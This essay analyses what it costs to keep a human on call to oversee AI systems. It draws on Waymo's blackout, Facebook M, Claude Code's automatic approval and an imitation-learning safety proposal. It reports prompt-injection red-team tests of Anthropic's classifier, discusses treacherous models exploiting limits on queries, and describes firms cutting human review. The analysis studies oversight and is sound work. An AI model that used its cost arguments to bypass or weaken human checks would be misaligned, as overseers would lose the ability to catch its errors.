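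People who tried to reach Waymo also had to wait. Fortune (2025) describes a passenger in a stationary car who gave up on customer support after about three minutes and got out. According to SFCTA, Waymo acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of documents obtained by Fast Company. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the streets, and that the company complied (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

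### When every car asks at once

The blackout was a mild example of the simultaneous stop that Christiano had worried about in the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He was thinking of far more capable machines, and San Francisco still had human drivers, police officers and tow trucks to clear the streets. But as in the scenario he feared, cars with the same software met the same unfamiliar situation, became uncertain at the same time and requested help from the same people.

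Cohen and colleagues' query bound limits the expected number of queries from one imitator but not their timing, so it does not address this. Copies of an imitator that had learned from the same data would hold the same models, and those models would make conflicting predictions in the same cases. A thousand copies facing one blackout would therefore all query at once.

A simple queue shows how much timing matters. Suppose each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, which is an assumption because Waymo has not published the figure. Seventy agents then clear 140 requests a minute. If requests arrive independently at an average of 100 a minute, about 50 agents are busy at any time, and by the standard formula for such queues only about one request in 200 has to wait. If 1,000 cars ask together instead, the last answer arrives after

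$$\frac{1000}{140}\approx 7\ \text{minutes}$$

About 720 of the cars are still waiting after two minutes, when California starts to count a stop. If the whole fleet asked for advice at the same time, the longest wait would be the number of cars per agent multiplied by the time per answer. With 43 cars per agent and half a minute per answer, that is about 21 minutes.

Answering every car once doesn't clear the backlog if each car soon reaches another dark signal. Suppose all 829 cars in the area requested advice at every signal and took two minutes to drive between signals. At 140 answers a minute, each car would get one about every six minutes and spend about four of those minutes waiting. Removing the queue would take roughly 170 agents. If the cars requested advice at only one signal in ten, about 20 agents would be enough.

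If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per answer could have finished in 50 minutes, but the blackout lasted many hours. So the queue must have formed because requests came in sharp bursts, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or many agents were busy with other cities or not certified for this kind of request. Traffic that kept cars from moving after they received an answer would have made the delays worse.

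In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggests another cause. He has seen driverless car companies use poor methods for sorting and assigning requests, which can create longer delays than a shortage of staff would explain. Pictures from the blackout show some Waymo cars blocking others. If the first car in a lane of ten is last in the queue, the nine behind it can't move even after agents answer them, and those answers may be out of date by the time the lane clears. Agents who treat each car separately can't easily see which one to release first.

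He also thinks agents may have answered but the cars rejected everything they suggested. Waymo's explanation was a backlog of requests, which makes this less likely to be the main cause. Still, Cohen and colleagues' imitator could not fail by rejecting human suggestions.

Smith also questions the cars' classification. Under the industry's scale, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without human help. He says a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. By this standard, a system that depends on a quick human answer to avoid causing harm is less autonomous than its maker claims, even if it rarely needs one.

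### Asking less often

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars requested confirmation from staff. It said it had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. By the end of January, it could mark a region as without power, so that cars there would attribute dark traffic signals to the outage and send fewer requests. It had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests.

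Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how they use the information. If one person's confirmation that a district has lost power resolves the doubt for every car there, a single human judgement replaces hundreds of identical ones. This is like the imitator's models agreeing because they have better evidence. But if the update lets cars proceed without reducing their uncertainty, it resembles raising α to reduce the number of queries, and it removes the person from cases where she might have noticed a danger. Outsiders can't tell which of these Waymo did without knowing the rule that determines when a car asks for help.

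Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, described a different safeguard in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its agents are and can make fewer cars available, call in more staff or move work to another centre. Reducing the number of cars limits how many can need help at once, but only helps if the company does it before the surge. Waymo's four centres can also take over each other's work, which protects against the loss of a building, but the problem in San Francisco was that requests outnumbered the agents on duty.

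A worse emergency could cut the connection. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Waymo says a car that loses contact can continue to a suitable place and pull over. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might need such a place at once, on streets blocked by rubble and stalled traffic.

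Since then, Waymo cars have blocked streets for other reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some ran out of battery while stuck in San Francisco traffic (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several stopped on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service in the city (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither article gives a backlog of requests as a cause, so these incidents don't show that the changes made after the blackout failed.

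The flooding shows how hard it is to make driverless cars cautious enough to stay out of the water but not so cautious that they block the road beside it. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

More remote staff would not help with a mistake the car doesn't detect. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into closed construction zones, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that one car had also tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to slow traffic. A car that confidently misreads such a situation would not request help, and neither would an imitator that has discarded the correct model.

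Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 3,800 cars by September, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. If the number of agents on duty had stayed at 70, each would have covered about 54 cars, but Waymo appears to have published no newer staffing figure. The state requires Waymo to report where and for how long its cars stop, but Hatlestad (2026) complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that the company has redacted much of this from the public versions. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and opposes the expansion of robotaxis, but the missing data would matter to anyone judging the system.

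New rules may focus on the wrong delay. When Markey published his findings in March, he urged the federal road safety regulator to investigate and announced a bill that would set standards for network delay, staff location and qualifications, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A limit on network delay would have made little difference in the blackout, when, by Waymo's account, the cars were waiting for staff to respond. Regulators could instead limit total response time and require companies to show that they can meet that limit when every car in a district requests help at the same time.

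## What a human on call costs per decision, and why operators remove them

Waymo pays about 70 remote agents at any given hour, whether or not its cars need their help. The operator of an imitator has the same kind of expense, because someone has to be on call even as the imitator improves and sends fewer queries.

### The cost of one decision

The average cost of a decision, C, has four parts:

$$C = m + r\,a\,P + \left(\frac{1}{N}-r\,a\right)S + r\,T\,D$$

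The first, m, is the machine cost. The second is the cost of answering time, where r is the query rate, a is the time per answer in hours and P is the demonstrator's hourly pay. The third is the cost of standby. With N decisions an hour, each decision needs 1/N hours of cover, and the operator pays S for each hour the demonstrator is available but not answering. The fourth is the cost of delay, where T is the response time in hours and D is the cost of delaying one decision by an hour.

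Suppose the demonstrator costs $50 an hour whether she is answering or waiting, the imitator makes 10,000 decisions an hour, and each answer takes her 30 seconds.

| | 1% query rate | 0.01% query rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per hour | 100 | 1 |
| Time spent answering, per hour | 50 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Human cost per answer | $0.50 | $50 |
| Answering time, per decision | $0.0042 | $0.00004 |
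| Standby cost, per decision | $0.0008 | $0.00496 |
| Human cost per decision | $0.005 | $0.005 |

When S equals P, the query rate cancels out and the human cost is P/N. A hundredfold fall in queries saves the operator nothing, because the human is paid as much to wait as to answer. Round-the-clock cover costs $438,000 a year in both columns. To reduce that, the operator has to pay less for waiting, share the human among several imitators, or dismiss her.

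Keeping her on call costs less if she can wait at home or do other useful work between queries. If standby costs $10 an hour, the cost of an answer falls from $50 to about $10. But if she then takes ten minutes longer to respond, this saves money only when each minute of delay costs less than about $4.

Delay costs less per decision as queries get rarer. At a 1 per cent query rate, the demonstrator is busy for most of the hour. By the standard formula for a single queue, a query waits 75 seconds on average before she starts on it. If each minute of delay, including the time she takes to answer, costs $1, that adds 1.75 cents to the average decision, more than three times her pay. At a 0.01 per cent query rate, delay adds 0.005 cents.

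These figures assume that the imitator can work on other cases while it waits for an answer. If each decision depends on the last, it must stop at every query. An imitator with a 1 per cent query rate then works for 36 seconds, waits for 30, and makes about 5,500 decisions an hour instead of 10,000, so the human cost per decision nearly doubles.

The machine cost may not be small either, because Cohen and colleagues' imitator has to run every model it keeps. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano pointed out that efficient learning methods are likely to run a single model most of the time. He thought running all the plausible ones could multiply the computation by ε/δ, the ratio he feared might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If one prediction costs a tenth of a cent, running even five models costs half a cent, as much as the human at the prices assumed here.

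Cohen wrote in the same discussion that he thinks about the long-run percentage of queries an operator would tolerate, not their total number. The percentage is the right measure for answering time, because the time a human spends answering per decision rises and falls with the query rate.

A limit on the total number of queries would also be less safe than a limit on the percentage, because nobody would answer once the total was used up. Christiano argued that if operators will answer only a billion queries, and a billion competent treacherous models are waiting to do harm, the operators will lose at least as much as they would from the billionth-best opportunity for harm. Cohen doubted that treacherous models would use up the queries, since each would have to give up its own chance to do harm for the sake of the others.

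Neither measure includes the cost of keeping the demonstrator on standby. That cost depends on how long the operator has to keep her available, and the theorem doesn't specify when she can leave.

### Sharing one person among many imitators

If 100 imitators each query once an hour, one person can answer them all in 50 minutes. The price of an answer falls back to $0.50, and the human cost per decision drops from 0.5 cents to 0.005 cents.

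Larger pools shorten waits further, because somebody in a large group is nearly always free. When one person serves 100 imitators, the average query waits 75 seconds. A hundred people serving 10,000 imitators are equally busy, but only about 5 per cent of queries wait, and the average wait across all queries is well under a second.

Sharing a person among imitators saves less if she needs time to understand each case. Somebody who follows one travel agency all day may answer in 30 seconds, but one who covers a hundred agencies has to find out who the client is. If that takes 15 minutes, she can serve at most four imitators. Each answer then costs $12.50, and sharing saves 75 per cent instead of 99 per cent.

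Large pools also work well only when queries arrive independently. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars when requests arrive in batches. In their scheme, a car that expects trouble ahead simulates many possible versions of the next few seconds and sends them to the centre, where different people answer them at the same time. Larger batches make the car safer because they cover more of what might happen and let several people check the same scene.

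Daw and colleagues distinguish two goals for such a centre: having enough staff to start on at least part of a new batch immediately, or enough to start on all of it. When requests arrive singly, the two goals are the same. With batches, the second is much more demanding, because the centre needs at least as many free people as jobs in the batch. Daw and colleagues prove that if batches and staff grow in proportion, the workload relative to the size of the staff settles into a fixed pattern of sudden jumps and gradual declines. So when growth makes the batches larger rather than more frequent, the usual advantage of a large pool of staff disappears.

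They still conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than a safety driver in every car, even with 2018 technology. That is plausible when cars request help independently, but they only consider batches of requests that come from one car at a time. If a blackout made every car request help at once, the batch would be as large as the fleet. For 10,000 imitators, answering every request within a minute at 30 seconds each would take 5,000 people. The human cost per decision would then be a quarter of a cent, half the cost of giving each imitator its own person.

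Sharing a demonstrator also changes whom the imitator copies. One demonstrator can easily serve many copies of an imitator that has learned from her, but imitators of different people each need their own. If any free employee may answer, the imitator learns from a mixture of people and ends up copying the department as a whole instead of one person. That may suit a refund office but not a client who chose a particular travel agent.

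### When an answer is worth its price

If one answer in 1,000 prevents a loss, a $0.50 answer pays for itself when that loss exceeds $500, and a $50 answer when it exceeds $50,000.

The comparison makes late queries look like poor value only because it assumes they are no more likely to matter than early ones. Suppose one decision in a million is dangerous and the imitator queries the demonstrator on every such decision. At a 1 per cent query rate, one answer in 10,000 prevents a loss; at 0.01 per cent, one in 100 does. Each answer costs a hundred times as much at the lower rate but is a hundred times as likely to prevent a loss, so the break-even loss is $5,000 at both rates. An operator should therefore ignore the price per answer and compare the demonstrator's annual pay with the losses she prevents in a year.

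Estimating those losses is hard when they are rare. Suppose the imitator has improved until it queries her only once a day, so that each answer costs $1,200, and one answer in 1,000 prevents a loss of $2 million. On average she prevents $730,000 of losses a year for $438,000 in pay, so she is worth keeping. But a dangerous case comes up only once every 2.7 years on average, and a third of operators will go three years without one, spending $1.3 million on her in that time without preventing a loss.

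An operator can reason correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from such a period. Suppose the operator is at first 75 per cent sure that the danger is real, and expects no losses if it isn't. The demonstrator seems to be worth $548,000 a year, so the operator keeps her. After three years without a loss, the operator updates by Bayes' rule and is only 50 per cent sure. The demonstrator now seems to be worth $365,000 a year, which is less than her pay, so the operator dismisses her.

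Even this assumes that the operator notices when an answer prevents a loss. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the demonstrator chooses an action, and the record doesn't show what the imitator would have done instead. If she sends a polite reply to a client whom one of the models would have insulted, the operator sees an ordinary email. The operator could log what each model favoured and have somebody review the cases where a model's choice would have done harm, but that adds labour.

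Other people may also bear most of the loss. If one answer in 1,000 prevents a loss, a $50 answer is worth buying when that loss exceeds $50,000, counting the harm to everyone. An operator who would bear only a tenth of the loss gains from buying the answer only when the loss exceeds $500,000. Between those two amounts, dismissing the demonstrator saves the operator money but costs everyone else more than the operator saves. Bankruptcy has the same effect, because a company with $1 million in assets can't lose more than $1 million. If answers cost $1,200 each and one in 1,000 still prevents a loss, that company would spend more on the demonstrator than she could save it, however many people the accident would hurt.

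### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's permission prompts once made the user the human on call, and the main drawback was delay. When Anthropic first offered automatic approval as an option, it explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users couldn't start a large task and walk away because they were prompted for every file change and command. An agent that stops for permission late in the evening may do nothing more until morning.

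On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users are still on call, but for far fewer decisions, because a classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return.

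Vorwerck reports in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than before. Anthropic says that, among business customers that adopted automatic approval, people who use it ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), but it gives no method for this figure. Keen users may have been the first to switch, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

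If the figure is even roughly right, though, operators have a strong incentive to remove the prompts. Suppose a developer earns $100,000 a year ($50 an hour for 2,000 hours) and the extra output without prompts is worth a quarter of that, or $25,000. To be worth keeping, the prompts would have to prevent one $1 million loss a year for every 40 developers.

On safety, Anthropic argues that the prompts prevented very little. In its test with planted commands, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds of a $50-an-hour developer's time. Without a classifier, stopping one dangerous command takes about 74,000 prompts, or $5,100 of developer time. With the classifier in place, stopping one more takes about 1.8 million prompts, or roughly $120,000. Anthropic also argues that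 tiresome prompts drive people to switch off all checks, and says that Gusto, a software company, adopted automatic approval for that reason.

Two outside companies tested the classifier for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and it also did better on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried to take control of Claude with malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with automatic approval on. We can learn little about the classifier from that result, because an average of only 0.09 per cent of such attacks succeeded against the same models with every permission check switched off.

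On this evidence, replacing habitual clicking with the classifier probably made most users safer as well as faster. The case for removing an imitator's demonstrator is weaker. Claude Code asked its users about nearly everything, and most of the commands were harmless, whereas Cohen and colleagues' imitator queries the demonstrator only where its models disagree. Anthropic also had the classifier to replace its users' approval, but an imitator that loses its demonstrator has only the models that disagree.

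Kai Zhou of Nuro, a driverless car company, was one of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed, and had built a tool closer to the imitator. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved about 90 per cent of them and passed anything sensitive to a person. He dropped the project when automatic approval arrived. He now runs three or four sessions in parallel, and once left an agent working from 10 pm until 5 am.

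Zhou still checks by hand the comments that Claude writes on colleagues' code. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks every step when Claude works on live infrastructure, and told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic gives similar advice about high-stakes infrastructure changes. Zhou and Kunsman are satisfied customers in an article by the seller, but they keep a human on the decisions with the largest possible losses, which is consistent with the break-even rule.

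### Facebook M

Facebook had the opposite problem with M, an assistant in its Messenger app that booked restaurants, bought plane tickets and argued with cable companies. M received too many queries for Facebook to justify keeping the people who answered them.

According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, M drafted a reply, and a contractor either approved it or wrote a better one, so that the system could learn from both. By this account, the query rate was 100 per cent. An MIT Technology Review article quoted by Big Medium reports that people took over only when the software failed. Either way, contractors were on duty around the clock for more than two years.

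In 2015 Facebook had "a few dozen" of these trainers for a few hundred users, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. If that meant 36 trainers and 300 users, each trainer served about eight users. Fortune (2015) predicted that such an arrangement would never scale to Messenger's 700 million users. Serving them all at the 2015 ratio would have taken 84 million trainers. For 10,000 trainers to be enough, the human work per user would have had to fall by a factor of more than 8,000.

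David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said in November 2015 that he thought M had a good chance of scaling up. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) reports that M was still a limited test of about 2,000 people when Facebook closed it on 19 January 2018. Facebook refused to say how many trainers it employed, so outsiders can't calculate how far the need for them fell.

Facebook also gave no reason for closing M beyond saying that it had learned a lot from the project. Labour cost is the most likely explanation, but BuzzFeed News suggested that Facebook's priorities had changed after scandals over false news and foreign propaganda, and The Register thought M was little better than other chatbots.

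Facebook could afford more staff. It was then adding 4,000 content moderators to the 3,500 it already had, and it offered M's contractors other jobs. It was willing to pay thousands of people to make decisions when mistakes could damage the whole company, but a restaurant booking is worth far less. Users could also ask M for almost anything, so new kinds of requests must have kept arriving. At an assumed $20 an hour and 30 seconds per reply, a user who sent M ten messages a day would have cost Facebook about $600 a year.

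Facebook kept only M Suggestions, a feature that offers stickers, ready-made replies and taxi bookings during a conversation. The company removed the human by limiting the service to what the software could do alone.

### Safety drivers

Early driverless cars carried a safety driver, who sat behind the wheel and took over when necessary. This is the most expensive form of standby because it requires one person per machine at all times. At $50 an hour and an average speed of 20 miles an hour, a safety driver costs $2.50 a mile. At the same wage and speed, Waymo's 70 remote agents for 3,000 cars would cost about 6 cents a mile.

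Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). On these assumptions, safety drivers for all those miles would have cost about $154 million.

California has allowed companies to test vehicles without a driver since 2018, but until April 2026 it set no minimum distance that they had to test with a driver first. The minimum is now 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, which costs about $125,000 in wages, and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

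These distances are too short to show that removing the driver is safe. If a company covers 50,000 miles without a serious failure, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock, whom Daw and colleagues cite, calculated that it could take hundreds of billions of miles to show that driverless cars are as reliable as human drivers. Companies can supplement road miles with simulations and data on minor incidents, but they decide to remove the driver long before they have observed how often the worst accidents happen.

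Once an operator removes its safety drivers, one bad accident can cost more than the drivers would have. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by not showing officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. A safety driver might well have kept the car from moving again, but the loss of the permit also depended on how Cruise behaved afterwards.

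### What keeps people in place

Liability can make operators pay for harm to others, which brings their break-even point closer to everyone else's. It works less well against companies that can't afford to pay, and small penalties may have no effect on large ones. When California began letting police cite driverless cars for traffic violations, Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company.

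Insurance could help operators who underrate rare losses. A single operator may see no dangerous case for years, but an insurer with 1,000 such customers would see about 365 a year. In the earlier example, the insurer would have to charge at least $730,000 a year more to cover an operator without a demonstrator, so the operator would keep the demonstrator for $438,000. The insurer could set the premium correctly only if some operators had already worked without a human and reported what happened. It would also struggle if copies of one imitator all failed on the same day, because it could not spread that loss over its other customers.

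The law can also require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely, and they must be aware of automation bias. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

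For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't set a response time, limit how many systems one person can oversee, or require a human to approve each decision, so an operator might comply with one overseer for a great many imitators. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law exempts a use in policing, migration, border control or asylum because the requirement would be disproportionate. Where this rule applies, it in effect sets the query rate at 100 per cent and doubles the answering time.

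These duties have not yet begun. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An imitator that handles refunds or restaurant bookings would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

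A legal duty can also lead operators to keep a human only for show. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once somebody is reviewing the output. If the law requires a person but nobody measures what she catches, the cheapest way to comply is to let her spend two seconds on each case instead of 30. At $50 an hour, that cuts the cost of her time from 42 cents an answer to 3 cents.

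California's rules for driverless vehicles are more specific. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces standards for the licences, permits and training of remote staff. Under certain conditions, the state can also order a company to put a test driver or support worker back in its cars. Before April 2026, its only formal penalties were to suspend or revoke the permit. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News. Digital Policy Alert reports that the state's emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

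The 30-second limit applies to calls from police officers and firefighters, not to requests from the cars. To meet it, a company must still pay someone to be near the telephone at all hours. At $50 an hour, staffing one desk around the clock costs $146 per car per year for a fleet of 3,000 cars and $43,800 for a fleet of ten.

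## Whether the design can compete with autonomous systems

Keeping a human on call is worth the money only if the resulting system is better value than the three alternatives. The demonstrator could do all the work herself, an autonomous system could do it without waiting for any human decision, or a learned predictor could guess the demonstrator's answer wherever the imitator would have queried her.

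A design can lose to autonomous systems because it takes too many resources to build or because the finished system does too little. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats these as failures of training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A design has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could build it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill. Hubinger thinks a design needs both, because a safe system that nobody can use does nothing about the dangers of the systems people use instead.

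### The cost of building an imitator

Developers of most AI systems pay for training first and operation afterwards. The imitator never stops training, which Cohen and colleagues call the "obvious downside" of their design. The cost of the demonstrator's answers is mostly a building cost at first and mostly a running cost later. A customer who buys an imitator of her own staff therefore starts with a system that queries them constantly, while a rival can sell her a product that works without them from the first day.

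The imitator also needs several models of the demonstrator, and they have to disagree where her behaviour is in doubt. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested training a population of neural networks from different random starting points. She also suggested training a second model for each prediction to predict the opposite, then comparing how easily the two models learn.

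Suppose a developer leads its rivals by six months and needs three months to train one large model on all its hardware. Training five models one after another takes 15 months, a year longer than training one, so the developer loses its lead. If the five models share the first nine-tenths of their training and are trained separately only for the last tenth, the total is 4.2 months and the developer keeps most of its lead. But models that share most of their training may also share their mistakes, and then they agree in exactly the cases where the imitator should query the demonstrator.

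One advantage of training by imitation is that people have already produced a great deal to imitate. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a score, can be slow and expensive when each trial happens in the real world. Hubinger thought that imitating human language, including images and video, would probably be competitive for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He added that the low cost of imitation is irrelevant if powerful systems need reinforcement learning. In July 2026, OpenAI, a leading developer, was applying reinforcement learning to its latest models intended for release, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

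### Speed

Suppose a task takes a human ten hours and a machine ten minutes. The imitator works at the machine's speed but makes five queries in sequence and waits five minutes for each answer.

| | Time for the task | Speed relative to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 10 hours | 1 |
| Autonomous system | 10 minutes | 60 times |
| Learned predictor in place of the human | 10 minutes | 60 times |
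| Imitator with five queries | 35 minutes | 17 times |

If the task involves 500 decisions, five queries are a query rate of only 1 per cent, yet they remove more than two-thirds of the speed advantage. In general, if the human needs H minutes, the machine needs M, and each of n queries takes W, the advantage is

$$\frac{H}{M+nW}$$

Faster hardware reduces only the machine time, M. If M falls from ten minutes to one, the autonomous system becomes 600 times as fast as the human, but the imitator becomes only 23 times as fast. The 25 minutes of waiting keep the imitator below 24 times the human's speed, however fast the hardware. With M at ten minutes, the imitator takes 3.5 times as long as the autonomous system, and with M at one minute it takes 26 times as long.

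The imitator could make many queries and still finish sooner than the human working alone, since it would take 118 five-minute queries to use up the whole ten hours. Long waits are a bigger risk than frequent ones. If one of the five queries arrives at night and waits eight hours, the task takes eight and a half hours, only an hour and a half less than doing it by hand.

An operator with many separate tasks can let the imitator start another while it waits, so the demonstrator's working time becomes the limit. Suppose she works for one minute of each five-minute wait. Each task then needs five minutes from her, so in ten hours she can support at most 120 tasks, compared with the one she could have done herself. That is a large gain for a firm whose customers are content to wait half an hour, but her time still limits how many tasks the system can handle, while an autonomous system has no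 such limit.

### The demonstrator's level as a ceiling

An imitator tries to act as its demonstrator would, so it can't be expected to act much better. The safety argument depends on this limit. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They contrast imitators with agents that developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". But this limit also means that an imitator will not produce a cure that no human could devise.

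The unlikely-event theorem likewise applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Cohen and colleagues have accidents in mind, but the theorem covers any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting, and a scientific breakthrough is usually such an event.

The design can do better than the one person it imitates because the theorem compares them over the same number of steps, not the same number of hours. Consider a chemist who has a 1 per cent chance of finding a useful compound in a year's work, and suppose each year's attempts are independent. An imitator 17 times as fast does 17 years of her work in one year, which raises the chance to about 16 per cent. A hundred copies do 1,700 years of her work in the same time, and success is almost certain.

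In practice the copies would share her habits and try many of the same ideas, so the gain would be smaller. There would be no gain if finding the compound required an idea she would never have. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and a thousand fast copies of a strong amateur would not match those programs.

The demonstrator herself can't be copied. If each of the hundred imitators finishes a task every 35 minutes and needs five minutes of her time per task, together they need more than 14 people answering without a break. Copies that pool her answers would soon ask for help less often, but until then the operator has to run fewer copies or let other chemists answer too.

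The imitator can exceed the demonstrator if it drafts ten solutions and only the best is kept. This works where quality is easy to measure, as with a program that has to pass tests. It also loosens the safety limit, because a bad action has ten chances to appear. If the operator chooses once among ten finished drafts, disaster is at most ten times as likely as with a single draft. If the system picks the best of ten at each of ten successive steps, the limit rises by a factor of up to 10¹⁰.

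Another way is to imitate a person who has help. In imitative amplification, one of the designs Hubinger reviews, a human answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the two working together. They then repeat the process with the improved model. Taken to its limit, this produces something like a huge tree of people, each of whom can pass parts of a question to others. Such a system could compete on any problem that people can break into easier pieces. If trees of people can't reproduce a flash of insight, it would fail on problems that require one.

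However, the tree requires many queries to the demonstrator. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano considered limiting the chance of catastrophe to 1 + ε times the demonstrator's own. He thought the number of queries would have to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, and that in a tree of N people ε might need to be as small as 1/N. A tree of a million people would then need something like a million queries, unless there is a way to avoid the problem. Christiano asked whether there was one but did not claim to have it.

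Some people would replace strict imitation with process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer rewards a system for steps that look good to her, not for the results they bring. The system can then find steps she would not have thought of, as long as she can recognise their merit. In *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, Cohen agreed "in a sense" that this is about as risky as imitation and may be more competitive. His reservation was that once the overseer discusses a proposal with a large group of people or AI assistants, the proposal is already having effects in the world. If the claim is right, the imitator's closest competitor may be process-based reinforcement learning, which is also a cautious design.

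### How autonomous the agents of 2026 are

The autonomous system in the speed example never needs help, but the agents people use for long tasks still do. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that the claim rests on the company's own metrics.

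OpenAI also reported that, over six months, its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and estimate how long each task would have taken a human, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The figure doesn't measure how many interventions each task needed or how long the agent waited.

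These interventions differ somewhat from queries, because a researcher may step in after noticing a mistake or changing her mind, whereas the imitator calls her. But they show that at this length of task, the imitator's competitor is often an agent with a human close by. If five interventions of five minutes each were typical, that agent would be no faster than the imitator in the example.

Even so, the human's role is shrinking. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote. The imitator's selling point is that it calls a person a few times a day, but the agents it competes with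 may soon need no more attention than that.

When AI produced code faster than people could check it, one software company kept up by letting more changes through without human review, rather than by getting its reviewers to work faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studies this company, which had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

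Changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. If that rise covers the same period as the review figures, people reviewed nearly 40 per cent more changes, but the number that nobody reviewed grew fivefold. Changes written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

This does not seem to have done obvious damage. The number of changes that developers later reversed rose by a factor of only 1.4, so reversals fell as a share of all changes. That is evidence in favour of the autonomous system, but it covers only faults that somebody noticed soon enough to reverse, not slow damage such as a design that becomes hard to maintain.

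Later studies describe a similar strain. According to research summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), many changes that agents submit to shared code repositories get no human review, and people often spend their effort on guiding the agent instead of inspecting the result. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) found that developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. It also cites the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

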